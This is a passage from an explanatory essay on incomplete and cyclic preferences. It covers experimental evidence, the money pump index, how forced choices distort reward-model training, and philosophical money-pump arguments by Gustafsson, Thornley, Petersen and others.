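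Paying people for the gamble they picked would again have forced them to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore used the answers to estimate each person's preferences and paid according to what the estimate implied about other gambles, which gave people a reason to report the rankings they had. They also told participants that the estimate would ignore any "don't know" answers, so people had no reason to invent a ranking.

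39% of participants said "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. Participants seem to have understood the difference between that answer and a tie. When comparing a gamble with itself, 93% called it a tie and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They also tended to report ties when two gambles had similar payoffs and gaps when the payoffs were very different.

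Uncertainty about the word of the day explained little of why participants reported gaps in their preferences. Of those unsure of their estimate, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave new participants the exact probability, 37% still reported one. People seem to struggle mainly with weighing risk, so more information about the gambles would not have closed most of these gaps. Extrapolation that only adds facts would probably not close them either.

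Nielsen and Rigotti also suggest that many people have gaps in their preferences that they are unaware of. In 14% of the cases where participants had stated a strict preference, they picked the other gamble when forced to choose. Counting every such reversal as a sign of a gap raises the share of people with incomplete preferences from 39% to 98%. The 98% figure is weak evidence, because someone with a 5% chance of slipping at random on each of 45 comparisons would have about a 90% chance of at least one reversal.

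The pattern of reversals is more informative. Reversals were most common between options that other participants said they couldn't rank, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of gambles. This fits hidden gaps in people's preferences, but people who have a ranking could also produce this pattern if they make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Nielsen and Rigotti say that their data cannot rule out random variation.

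Forced choice also produced more contradictions, though how many more depends on whether cycles that contain a tie are counted. Violations of transitivity made up 4.0% of forced choices, but only 1.7% of the strict preferences people stated when they had all four answers. Including cycles with a tie, which are contradictory in the sense used here, raises the second figure to 3.3%. By that count, most of the contradictions remained even when people could say "I don't know".

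### Are there real cycles?

The classic evidence for cycles is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky used five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5, and each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. Some participants tended to choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours, because the chances looked almost the same, but the better chance when the gambles were far apart. Together, these choices form a cycle. Tversky had selected the eight participants from a larger group because they had already shown signs of choosing this way, so the experiment could show that cycles occur but not how common they are.

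Each participant faced every pair 20 times and did not always choose the same way. Tversky counted an option as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober challenged this step in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Suppose the traveller from the earlier example has one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB on any given day, each equally often. They will choose A over B on two-thirds of days, and the same is true of B over C and C over A. By Tversky's criterion they have a cycle, even though their ranking on any single day has none.

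A stricter test follows from what transitivity requires each time the person chooses. Whenever someone ranks A above B and B above C, they must also rank A above C. So if they always have some strict transitive ranking, however often it changes, these frequencies must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

and the same must hold for every other ordering of the three options. The traveller just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose around the circle 90% of the time would fail clearly, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the data sets were consistent with changing but transitive rankings.

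That weakens the evidence for cycles, but it doesn't show that people have complete rankings that change. The coin-tossing job-seeker also passes. They choose T+ over T every time, and they choose T over R and T+ over R half the time each, which gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. Frequencies alone can't distinguish a person whose ranking changes from day to day from one who has no ranking and picks at random.

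Shopping records offer evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2011, Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed a *money pump index* to measure how serious a shopper's inconsistencies are. The index is the share of spending that a trader could in principle extract by exploiting a cycle in the shopper's purchases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example in which a shopper buys two different baskets at different prices.

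| | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 | What the shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 11 | 8 | basket 1 |
| Second week | 7 | 9 | basket 2 |

In the first week the shopper pays 3 more than basket 2 would have cost, and in the second they pay 2 more than basket 1 would have cost. So they chose each basket when the other was cheaper. The index is the sum of the two differences divided by total spending, which is 5/20, or 25%. For a longer cycle, the index sums how much more each purchase cost than the next basket in the cycle would have cost at the same prices, then divides by the total spent on those purchases.

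Shoppers are usually summarized by the average over all their cycles, but the number of possible cycles grows very quickly, and 25 purchases allow more than a trillion of length ten. Kader's estimator samples cycles instead. It puts the purchases in a random order, builds a small set of cycles from which all the others can be constructed, and repeats this with new orders. It then adjusts the cycles' weights because it draws some lengths more often than others. Kader applied the estimator to the 396 households with inconsistent purchases in the data that Echenique and colleagues had used. It ran in seconds, and its results closely matched their approximation, which had counted only cycles of up to four purchases.

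The estimator solves a computational problem, but the index still relies on the assumption that a purchase reveals a preference. Kader infers that someone who pays 3 more for basket 1 values the upgrade at 3 or more. That doesn't follow if the shopper has no ranking of the two baskets, since they may have bought basket 1 out of habit. Their tastes may also have changed between the two weeks. The index measures how costly a pattern of choices could be, and a high score is compatible with either defect or with neither.

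### Forced comparisons in AI training

The same ambiguity affects the forced comparisons that developers use to align language models. The developer trains a *reward model* on the annotators' picks. This model gives each answer a score meant to predict such picks, and the developer uses the scores to train the language model further.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that forced choice makes an annotator with gaps look only partly rational. This result depends partly on the system's definition of rationality. Their standard model requires *negative transitivity*, which means that if a person strictly prefers X to Y, then for any third option Z they must prefer X to Z or Z to Y. The job-seeker prefers T+ to T, but does not prefer T+ to R or R to T. They therefore fail the condition before making any choice, even though their preferences are not contradictory. When they have to choose, they may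 also pick T over R one time and R over T another, which breaks a second condition that forbids preferring each option to the other.

A system that assumes a single utility function has to treat these reversals as errors. In one standard model, the probability that someone chooses X over Y is Φ((u(X) − u(Y))/(√2σ)), where u is their utility, σ is the size of their random error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is one half when the utilities are equal and rises towards one as u(X) − u(Y) increases.

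No utilities can fit the coin-tossing job-seeker's choices. They choose T and R equally often, and T+ and R equally often, so the model would have to give all three posts equal utility. It would then predict an even split between T+ and T, but the job-seeker always chooses T+. If the data contain each comparison equally often, the best compromise places R halfway between T and T+. The fitted model then predicts that the job-seeker will choose T+ over R about 68% of the time, when the true figure is 50%, and T+ over T about 83% of the time, when the true figure is 100%. It therefore implies a preference about research that the job-seeker doesn't have, and understates their preference for T+ over T.

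The error also affects how much an AI trusts its user, because in Benavoli and colleagues' model it has less reason to defer to someone whose choices look unreliable.

Adding an "I cannot rank these" answer would prevent some of this damage. A developer could leave comparisons with that answer out of the training data, as Nielsen and Rigotti did in their estimates. But the reward model would still score both options, and so rank them. To preserve the gap, the developer would also have to train the system to predict the "cannot rank" answer. Scoring the options separately on several criteria would not be enough because, as Wang points out, each of two options may be better in some respect whether the person is indifferent between them, has a gap or clearly prefers one.

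Developers also often combine the choices of many annotators. If half firmly prefer one answer and half firmly prefer the other, the combined data look like data from annotators who cannot rank the answers. Showing some pairs to the same annotator more than once would help distinguish disagreement between annotators from individual indecision.

### Questions that separate the defects

No single question is decisive, but several together can narrow down the explanation. The table shows the typical result of each question. In the last row, the person makes no random errors, so that the cycle is easy to see.

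| The person's state | Can answer "equal" or "I cannot rank these" | Same forced choice, repeated | One option slightly improved | Can pay a little to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | "equal" | mixed | always takes the improved option | does not pay |
| Has a gap | "I cannot rank these" | often mixed | still mixed | may pay |
| Has a ranking but makes errors | usually names one | mostly one way | slightly more picks for the improved option | may pay if time would reduce errors |
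| Has a cycle | names one in each pair | the same circle every time | same circle, if the improvement is small enough | does not pay when comparing two options |

The first question is the easiest to ask, but it misses gaps that people don't notice. It also can't separate two reasons for being unable to rank a pair. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish between options whose values are too close for the person to tell apart and options that pull the person in different directions. The coffee drinker comparing neighbouring cups has the first problem, and the job-seeker has the second. Both might say "I cannot rank these", though the drinker could rank the cups with a more sensitive sense of taste.

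Another way to detect ties is to let people choose more than one option. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment that did this and allowed only some participants to avoid choosing. Stable preferences, possibly with ties or gaps, explained the decisions of nearly 60% of participants well.

Repeated trials are needed to distinguish cyclic preferences from chance, since a few random choices could also form a cycle. But repetition may also change the preferences it is meant to measure. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence that students who had to choose every time became more consistent as the experiment went on, even without new information. The students may have been working out preferences they did not have at the start. An interviewer who repeats a question often enough could therefore lead someone to form a preference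 while trying to find out whether they have one. Varying the order of the options and leaving time between trials would make it harder for people to answer from habit or memory.

Slightly improving one option is the best way to check an apparent tie, though Raleigh objects that this test assumes transitivity. The test also takes several extra questions for each suspicious pair, and even 45 options make 990 pairs. Nielsen and Rigotti found that people tend to reverse themselves on the same comparisons that others say they cannot rank. An interviewer could therefore get by with fewer questions by using a few people's "don't know" answers to decide where to test everyone else more closely.

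## What do money pumps show about contradictory preferences?

Even when careful questioning confirms that someone's preferences form a cycle, the person may be content with each preference, so changing them in extrapolation requires a reason. The usual reason is the threat of a *money pump*, a series of offers that leaves someone paying for what they could have kept for free. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in 1955. A professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate post at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant post at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. Because the professor always prefers one of the other posts to the current one, the head of department can keep charging for each move.

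### The standard pump

The house-hunter prefers the flat (F) to the house (H), the house to the cottage (C), and the cottage to the flat. Suppose they already have the flat, and a trader makes three offers:

1. Swap the flat for the cottage. They prefer the cottage, so they accept.
2. Swap the cottage for the house. They prefer the house, so they accept.
3. Swap the house for the flat, for a small fee. Call the flat with the fee deducted F−. They prefer the flat to the house by 3 units, so if the fee costs them less than that, they prefer F− to H and accept.

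They now have F−, and they could have kept F by refusing the first offer.

This pump works only on someone who takes each offer as it comes. *Money-Pump Arguments* requires the victim to know the whole series in advance, because losing to a better-informed trader need not be a sign of irrationality. A house-hunter who knows the series can use *backward induction*, working out the last choice first and reasoning back from it. At the third offer they would pay for the flat, so accepting the second offer leads to the flat with a fee (F−), while refusing it leaves them with the cottage. They would refuse, because they prefer the cottage to the flat and presumably also to F−. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to the cottage, which they prefer to the flat, so they make that one free swap and stop.

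### The Upfront Money Pump

Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* overcomes this defence with a trader who repeats offers that the victim refuses. But the argument assumes that people would still trust themselves to choose rationally in the future even after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids that assumption by having the trader ask for the fee first.

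| Offer | If the house-hunter accepts | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a fee to keep the flat | F−, and the trader leaves | offer 2 |
| 2. Swap the flat for the house | H, and the trader leaves | offer 3 |
| 3. Swap the flat for the cottage | C, and the trader leaves | F, for free |

The house-hunter could keep the flat for free by refusing all three offers, but they won't if they reason by backward induction. At offer 3 they would take the cottage. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between the house and the cottage, and they would take the house. That makes offer 1 a choice between F− and the house, so they choose F− and pay the fee. This is a *forcing* money pump, because their preferences require them to take the losing step.

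The proof requires them to trust their own rationality only at offers they could reach without an irrational choice. Suppose they could reach offer 3 without an irrational choice. At offer 2 they would then have foreseen taking the cottage, and since they prefer the house, refusing it would have been irrational. So they can't reach offer 3 without an irrational choice. Now suppose they could reach offer 2 without an irrational choice. Refusing offer 2 would then be irrational, because it leads to offer 3, so they would take the house. They would have foreseen this at offer 1, and since they prefer F− to the house, they should have paid the fee. Refusing offer 1 is therefore irrational too.

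The loss can also grow. Suppose the house-hunter's preferences stay the same if the price of every home rises by the same amount. The trader could then open with the cottage minus a fee, which the house-hunter prefers to F−. The trader could also offer the house minus a fee before the cottage, and the flat minus two fees before the house. The house-hunter prefers each new first offer to whatever would follow it, and Gustafsson describes a version in which the victim pays over $1,000,000. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* gets around foresight in another way, by combining a modified pump with the principle of avoiding options that are worse in some respect and better in none.

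The argument needs one more step for cycles that contain ties. The coffee drinker ranks each cup equally with the next, but prefers the first cup, without sugar, to the last. If any small charge breaks a tie, the trader can charge slightly more for each cup than for the next sweeter one. The drinker then strictly prefers the sweeter cup in every neighbouring pair but, if the charges are small enough, still prefers the first cup to the last. These strict preferences form a cycle, so a longer version of the Upfront pump works on them. The argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore covers everything that counts as contradictory here, though for ties it relies on the same idea as the small-improvement test.

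### What the argument assumes

Besides foresight and the possibility of such a series of offers, the argument rests on four assumptions:

- *Paying for what one could keep for free is irrational*, at least for someone who knows all the offers in advance.
- *Past options do not bear on present choice.* What it is rational to do at an offer depends only on what can still happen from there.
- *Every strict preference is worth some payment.* If someone prefers the flat to the house, there is some fee small enough that they would still prefer the flat after paying it.
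- *Rational preferences must be safe in every possible situation.* If they would force someone into irrationality in one possible situation, they are irrational everywhere.

The first assumption is deliberately limited to paying, and does not imply that everyone who misses a gain is irrational. Suppose someone receives an endless series of offers, each of which adds to their money. If they accept them all, they must give everything back and pay a penalty. Someone with ordinary preferences must therefore stop somewhere, and wherever they stop, they could have had more. If missing a gain were irrational, no one could be rational in this situation.

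The third assumption looks doubtful for someone who cares only about whole coins. Gustafsson suggests replacing the fee with a small chance of losing a coin. The exploitation is then only probable, not certain, but the trader has nothing to lose.

The fourth assumption matters most for extrapolation. The house-hunter will probably never meet a trader like this, and Gustafsson does not try to show that cyclic preferences usually do any harm. The idea is that a person's rationality should not depend on whom they happen to meet. A designer who wants extrapolation to make people's preferences rational can use the argument as it stands, but one who wants to make people better off would also have to show that the cycle harms them in situations they are likely to face.

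### Resolute planning

The house-hunter might resolve at the start to refuse all three offers. If they kept to the plan, they would keep the flat for free. The difficulty comes at offer 3, where they would still rather have the cottage. Gustafsson considers several accounts of what the plan does at that point:

- They refuse the cottage against their own preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, since their preferences are supposed to include everything they care about.
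- They change their preferences, and now want the flat more than the cottage. This saves the fee, but only by giving up the cycle.
- They become unable to accept. Then making the plan is an extra option, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, and the original offers did not include it. If someone adds it, they can also attach a cost that makes it unattractive.
- They come to care about sticking to the plan. Gustafsson replies that a past decision gives no reason to act once the reasons behind it have lapsed. Even when they made the plan, they preferred the cottage to the flat.

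On a fifth account, people keep to a plan unless they prefer to leave it. This does not help here because the house-hunter does prefer to leave the plan. The account matters more for preferential gaps.

Gustafsson's reply about changing preferences seems right. Experiments suggest that people do not let others pump them indefinitely, and if they escape by revising their preferences, they have done what they should according to the argument. The reply about acting against a preference is more open to dispute, because it assumes that whether a choice is rational depends on the preferences someone has at that moment, which defenders of resolute choice reject.

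### Describing outcomes more finely

Perhaps the house-hunter prefers F− to the house, but prefers the house to "F− when I could have kept F". They could then refuse the first offer without acting against any preference. Gustafsson objects that if people could redescribe outcomes without limit, no set of choices would count as inconsistent. Two outcomes should therefore count as the same if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them, and as different otherwise.

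John Broome's example of Maurice shows why some redescription is legitimate. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, home to Rome, and mountaineering to home. This looks like a cycle, but Maurice would feel like a coward if he stayed at home to avoid the mountains, but not if he stayed there instead of visiting Rome. "Staying at home" therefore describes two different outcomes, and distinguishing them removes the cycle. An interviewer should look for differences like this before concluding that someone's preferences are contradictory.

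Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, agrees that redescription cannot explain away every cycle, but criticises another of Gustafsson's arguments, which does not involve a trader. In that argument, if all three homes are available at once, the house-hunter will prefer another home to whichever one they choose. Levy replies that someone's rankings of pairs need not determine what they prefer when choosing from all three. The house-hunter might choose the flat from all three and be satisfied with it, even if they prefer the cottage when only those two are available. If so, anyone extrapolating their values should also ask what they prefer among all three, because their answers about pairs don't show it.

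Gustafsson does not accept "having been pumped" as a difference that people may rationally care about. Gustafsson argues that the loss of the free flat is a sunk cost once the flat is out of reach, and that this is already so at offer 1, because the house-hunter can foresee that they will not keep it for free. A critic need not accept this last step, since the free flat is out of reach at offer 1 only because of the preferences whose rationality is in dispute. Gustafsson also acknowledges that the rule goes beyond asking for consistency, because it limits what people may care about. An extrapolator has less freedom to impose such limits. If someone still minds being taken for a fool after careful reflection, that is one of the values to extrapolate.

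### Defences of rational cycles

Some philosophers think a person can have cyclic preferences without being irrational. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, describes a hungry man choosing between pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 and saltimbocca, an Italian veal dish, for $6. An extra $2 hardly matters to him, but an extra $4 does. The table shows how much better or worse the first meal in each pair is than the second, in units of utility.

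| Comparison | Taste | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| spaghetti against pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| saltimbocca against spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| pizza against saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every total is positive, so he prefers the first meal in each row, and these preferences form a cycle. The taste differences add up, since two steps of 0.3 make 0.6, but the price differences don't. Two separate increases of $2 subtract 0.002 in total, while a single increase of $4 subtracts 0.799. Baumann thinks that the diner has made no mistake, and that most important choices involve several criteria, at least one of which has differences that don't add up, as with price here.

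Baumann has several replies to the money pump. Gustafsson does not discuss Baumann's paper, but has an answer to each of them.

- *A rational person would stop trading on realising what was happening.* That defeats the standard pump. In the Upfront pump, the victim understands everything from the start and pays for that reason.
- *The argument assumes that the diner could avoid having a cycle.* Gustafsson's target is the structure of the preferences, whether or not the person could have had others.
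- *Many people accept that ties need not be transitive, yet a pump works equally well against them.* Gustafsson agrees about the pump, and concludes that such ties are irrational too.
- *At worst, the diner's irrationality is blameless.* Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, and blame does not come into it.

The second reply is the hardest to settle. If the cycle follows from what the diner really cares about, telling him to be transitive means telling him to care about something else. But his cycle depends on treating $4 as a serious cost when it comes at once and as almost nothing when it comes in two halves. Many people would consider that a mistake once they noticed it, and extrapolation could include asking the diner whether he agrees. If he doesn't, Baumann's defence still holds.

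Chrisoula Andreou accepts more of Gustafsson's case, and in *Cashing out the money-pump argument* (2016) calls the money pump the staple argument against cyclic preferences. As Thoma explains in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them* (2024), Andreou argues in *Choosing Well* that rational people do not knowingly let themselves be pumped, but may have cyclic preferences, because rationality sometimes requires them to act against a preference. Andreou's main example is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who can turn up a dial that causes pain in return for money. He prefers each setting to the one below it, but prefers the first setting, with no pain and no money, to the last, with a fortune and torturous pain. Andreou's solution is that he also judges some settings good and others terrible, and should not end up in a worse category than he needed to. For money pumps, Andreou uses a separate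 principle, that it is irrational to end up with something that differs from another available option only by being worse in one respect.

Thoma argues that the person's preferences alone could achieve the same result. A rule from voting theory excludes an option if the person prefers some other option both to it and to everything they like less than it. The house-hunter prefers the flat without a fee to F−, and also to the house, which is the only option they like less than F−. The rule therefore excludes F− but allows the flat, the house and the cottage. If the house-hunter applies the rule to the whole series of offers, they must refuse to pay, even though they expect to end up with the house and prefer F− to the house.

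Gustafsson has another pump for people who look ahead in this way. The house-hunter holds a lottery ticket with an equal chance of the flat, the house and the cottage, and the trader first asks for one fee to leave the ticket alone. If they refuse, the trader waits for the draw and then, for two fees, offers the cottage if they won the flat, the flat if they won the house, or the house if they won the cottage. The house-hunter will accept any of these swaps if the two fees total less than 1 unit. Refusing to pay at the start therefore means an equal chance of each home minus two fees, so they pay one fee to avoid this.

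This pump still depends on what the house-hunter would do after the draw. If they would refuse the swap because they could have kept their winnings for free, they lose nothing. Andreou's defence therefore requires that past options can affect what it is rational to choose now. Gustafsson and Andreou agree that the house-hunter should not pay for a flat they could have kept for free. Gustafsson concludes that the cycle is irrational, and Andreou that people should not always act on their preferences. If Andreou is right, turning the house-hunter's preferences into a utility function removes a cycle they were entitled to keep.

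### Is there more reason to become coherent than less?

The AI researcher Katja Grace has asked whether incoherent agents have any more reason to become more coherent than less. Paying the fee looks like a loss if we compare F− with F directly. But the house-hunter also prefers F− to the house, the house to the cottage and the cottage to the flat, and by those three steps F− looks better than F. Why should they trust the single comparison over the other three? Grace gives the example of someone who thinks an apple is worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. They could move between any two combinations of apples and money through swaps they consider fair. If everything is in effect worth the same to them, they have no more reason to choose one reform of their values than another.

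One answer draws on Thoma's argument, elsewhere in the same paper, that preferences between whole options are summaries of what a person cares about in each respect, and that these summaries can be wrong. The flat and F− differ only in the fee, and nothing about the fee counts in its favour. Comparing the flat with the cottage means weighing location, space and much else, which leaves far more room for error. The house-hunter therefore has good reason to trust their judgement that the fee is a loss, and to suspect that at least one of the other three judgements is mistaken. The cycle alone would not give them this reason, which comes from what they care about.

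Another answer appeals to outside pressure. *Agency and Coherence* suggests that coherent agents will exploit incoherent ones, so selection against incoherence grows stronger once there is a population of coherent agents. Grace (2021) also defends the view that there is pressure in one direction, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. This pressure might explain why incoherent agents change or disappear, but it doesn't show that they would have endorsed the preferences they end up with, which is what value extrapolation has to establish.

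### Which preference has to go?

If Gustafsson is right, the house-hunter must give up at least one of the three preferences. The table shows what happens in the Upfront pump if they reverse one and keep the other two.

| Preference reversed | New ranking, best first | Result of the same three offers |
|---|---|---|
| none | none, since there is a cycle | the flat, minus a fee |
| cottage over flat | flat, house, cottage | the flat, no fee |
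| house over cottage | cottage, flat, house | the cottage, no fee |
| flat over house | house, cottage, flat | the house, no fee |

All three reversals protect the house-hunter equally well from the money pump, but each leaves them in a different home. The money pump therefore cannot show which of the three they would really want, so a method of repair needs other information to choose among them.

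The pump works whichever home the person starts with. Someone who begins with the house would pay a fee worth almost 2 units to keep it, and someone who begins with the cottage would pay almost 1. Reversing any one of the preferences stops the pump.

The house-hunter could also drop one of the preferences without reversing it. That would remove the contradiction, and their remaining preferences would no longer require them to pay in the Upfront pump. But it would leave a preferential gap between two of the homes, and money pumps against such gaps need a different argument.

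## What do money pumps show about missing rankings?

The job-seeker prefers the better-paid teaching post (T+) to the original one (T), and has no ranking of the research post (R) against either. These preferences contain no cycle, so the Upfront pump does not work on the job-seeker. The job-seeker can still make trades that leave them worse off, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone can force them to.

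### The Single-Souring Money Pump

As in the earlier example, the job-seeker could swap T+ for R and then R for T, losing the raise. Suppose they hold T+ and know that a trader will offer both swaps, the second only if they accept the first.

| What the job-seeker does | Where they end up |
|---|---|
| refuses the first offer | T+ |
| accepts the first offer and refuses the second | R |
| accepts both offers | T |

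The job-seeker's preferences permit each swap but require neither, so the pump is non-forcing. Someone who tossed a coin at each offer would lose the raise a quarter of the time.

The pump works only because the job-seeker has no ranking between R and T+, and still has none between R and the lower-paid T. If they ranked R equal to T+, they would prefer R to T and refuse the second offer.

*Money-Pump Arguments*, which takes this set-up from Ruth Chang, concedes that it is a poor way to exploit anyone. If the job-seeker stops at R, the trader has exchanged one post for another and may be no better off. The economist Peter Hammond devised a variant in which the job-seeker first decides whether to choose later between T and R or between T+ and R−, a slightly worse research post. Either way, they may end up with a post when they could have had a better version of it. This variant doesn't guarantee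 the trader a profit either.

### The argument for precaution

To construct a forcing pump, Gustafsson first argues that the job-seeker should refuse the first of the two offers. The argument has six steps:

1. Making both swaps is irrational for someone who knows the offers in advance.
2. If a person's beliefs and preferences are rational but a sequence of their choices is not, at least one of those choices is irrational. Gustafsson calls this *rational decomposition*.
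3. The second swap is not irrational. By then T+ is gone, and the job-seeker has no ranking of R and T.
4. So if they make both swaps, the first one is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person actually does later. Gustafsson calls this *future-choice independence*.
6. So the first swap is irrational even if they would then keep R.

The conclusion generalises to a *precaution principle*. People should not give up an option if this leaves them choosing between a worse version of it and something they don't prefer to that worse version. A job-seeker who follows the principle keeps T+, so the trader gets nothing.

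Wlodek Rabinowicz has challenged step 2. Suppose the job-seeker is torn between two complete rankings, one with R above T+ above T, and the other with T+ above T above R. The first ranking supports swapping T+ for R, and the second supports swapping R for T. But both rankings place T+ above T, so making both swaps is a mistake under either ranking. On this view, the sequence is irrational even though neither swap is irrational by itself.

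Gustafsson replies that a ban on the sequence could not guide anyone if no single choice broke a rule. One might answer that the ban could guide the job-seeker at the second offer, when they could remember T+ and refuse T. But then taking T would be irrational, which agrees with step 2 and contradicts step 3. So much of the dispute is about whether people may take into account options they no longer have.

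Step 5 has a strange consequence for a job-seeker who always keeps what they have when they lack a preference, and who knows this about themselves. They are certain that they would refuse T, but the argument makes no assumption about their beliefs, so it still rules out swapping T+ for R. The argument would allow them to accept R if it were the only offer, but not if they expect a later offer that they are sure to refuse. Gustafsson's earlier view, that the first swap is irrational only if the second follows, fits this case better. He gave it up because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on the future.

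Gustafsson also gives a more direct but less conclusive argument. Giving up T+ might lead to T, which is worse, and can't lead to anything the job-seeker prefers to T+, so it has a possible drawback and no possible benefit. But this counts R as no benefit simply because the job-seeker doesn't prefer it to T+. Research may offer them a great deal that teaching doesn't, which is partly why they can't rank the two.

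### The forcing version

The forcing pump needs one more teaching post, T−, which pays slightly less than T. The job-seeker prefers T+ to T, T to T−, and R to R−, but doesn't rank any teaching post against any research post. If gaps are equally robust on both sides, as Gustafsson assumes, small enough pay cuts and other worsenings will produce this pattern. The job-seeker again starts with T+, and the trader makes up to four offers.

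| Offer | If the job-seeker accepts | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Swap T+ for T | T, and the trader leaves | offer 2 |
| 2. Swap T+ for T− | T−, and the trader leaves | offer 3 |
| 3. Swap T+ for R | R, and the trader leaves | offer 4 |
| 4. Swap T+ for R− | R−, and the trader leaves | T+, with the raise |

As before, we start from the last offer. The job-seeker has no ranking of R− and T+, so they might choose either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave them with R−, which is worse than R, and could not lead to anything they prefer to R. By the precaution principle, they accept R.

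Offer 2 is then a choice between T− and R, and they might choose either. So refusing offer 1 could leave them with T−, which is worse than T, and could not lead to anything they prefer to T. By the same principle, they accept T and lose the raise they could have kept by refusing every offer.

Gustafsson calls this the Precaution Money Pump. Like the Upfront pump, it doesn't require people to trust themselves after an irrational choice. If the gaps remain when the differences in pay are larger, the trader can add earlier rounds and extract a large sum. But the pump depends on the precaution principle at offers 1 and 3, where the job-seeker's preferences alone would not force them to accept.

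### Refusing anything worse than what one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that agents can avoid all such pumps with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. In the Single-Souring pump, a job-seeker who swaps T+ for R has turned down T+, so they refuse T and keep R. The policy also lets them keep T+ from the start, so both research and the better-paid teaching post remain open to them.

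The policy also blocks the forcing pump. A job-seeker who has refused R at offer 3 won't accept R− at offer 4, and one who has refused T at offer 1 won't accept T− at offer 2. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to R or T+. Neither is worse than T, and T+ is better, so Gustafsson's precautionary reasoning now favours refusing offer 1.

Thornley also proves that the policy never requires people to act against a strict preference. The proof assumes that their strict preferences are transitive, that they know what offers are coming, and that they can foresee their own choices.

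1. Suppose the policy excludes Y because Y is worse than X, so the person must choose Z.
2. This goes against a strict preference only if they prefer Y to Z.
3. In that case they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, so by transitivity they prefer X to Z.
4. Everything they could get by turning down X was therefore worse than X.
5. Someone who foresaw this would not have turned X down, which contradicts the starting point.

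For the job-seeker, X is T+, Y is T and Z is R. Keeping R would go against their preferences only if they preferred T to R. If they did, they would never have given up T+ for R.

The house-hunter can't use the policy in the same way. By offer 3 of the Upfront pump, they have turned down the house and must choose between the flat and the cottage. They prefer the house to the cottage, so the policy excludes the cottage. But that leaves them with the flat, which they like less than the cottage. The proof fails for them because their preferences are not transitive.

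The policy may also need an extra rule for surprises. Suppose the job-seeker swaps T+ for R, and the research institute then withdraws its post. If only T and T− remain, the policy excludes both, although T is clearly better. Gustafsson can't use this case, because his argument requires the job-seeker to know all the offers in advance. But an AI acting in the real world would need a rule for such cases.

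### Petersen's theorems

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns this idea into a formal rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At each choice, the agent discards every plan that is worse than another available plan, then any plan ranked equal to a discarded one. It then chooses any remaining plan that was not worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage.

Petersen distinguishes two kinds of safety. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if it also never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. The job-seeker in the Single-Souring pump is already unexploitable, and the rule is meant to make the job-seeker opportunistic too.

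The theorems require preferences to satisfy only Suzumura's condition, not transitivity, so they cover any preferences that are incomplete but not contradictory. Petersen proves that the rule makes agents with such preferences opportunistic, whether they follow the plan that looks best at each stage or use backward induction. When outcomes are uncertain, the result for agents who follow the best-looking plan also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what they intend to do after it, a condition the result for backward induction does not need.

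Petersen also shows that backward induction does not guarantee opportunism if the agent rejects plans based only on how they compare at present. The rule must therefore require the agent to remember earlier options.

### Should options that are gone still count?

Imagine two job-seekers with the same preferences who both hold R. One gave up T+ to get it, and the other has never had an offer of T+. If someone now offers both of them T, Thornley's policy requires the first to refuse but allows the second to accept, even though they have the same options and differ only in their histories.

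Gustafsson considers a similar approach, on which people keep to a plan unless they prefer to leave it. If rationality required this, it would block the argument for completeness, but Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in people abandoning a plan when they do not prefer to continue. At offer 4 of the forcing pump, for example, the only objection to R− is that R was available earlier, and Gustafsson thinks an option that is no longer available gives the job-seeker no reason to refuse.

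That may be right about a single choice, but the job-seeker still needs some way to choose when they have no preference. They could toss a coin or take whichever post comes first alphabetically. Choosing based on what they already turned down goes against their preferences no more than these methods do, and it also protects them from losing the raise. So they have a good reason to adopt the policy, even if breaking it once would not be irrational.

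This is enough to predict that an agent that reliably follows the policy will avoid the losses, but it doesn't refute Gustafsson, whose precaution principle applies even to people who are certain how they will settle later choices. To reject Gustafsson's conclusion about rationality, a critic must reject one of the assumptions behind it. But Thornley's main target is the claim that advanced AI agents will have complete preferences because they would otherwise suffer such losses, and a policy that avoids the losses is enough to answer that claim.

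*On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay responding to Gustafsson's book, more generally rejects the assumption that only options still within reach matter. It argues that agents sometimes succeed by caring about what happens in branches they can no longer reach, which would also allow the house-hunter to keep the flat. Thornley's policy departs less from the assumption, because under it past options matter only when the agent's present preferences leave the choice open.

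### Is the policy completeness under another name?

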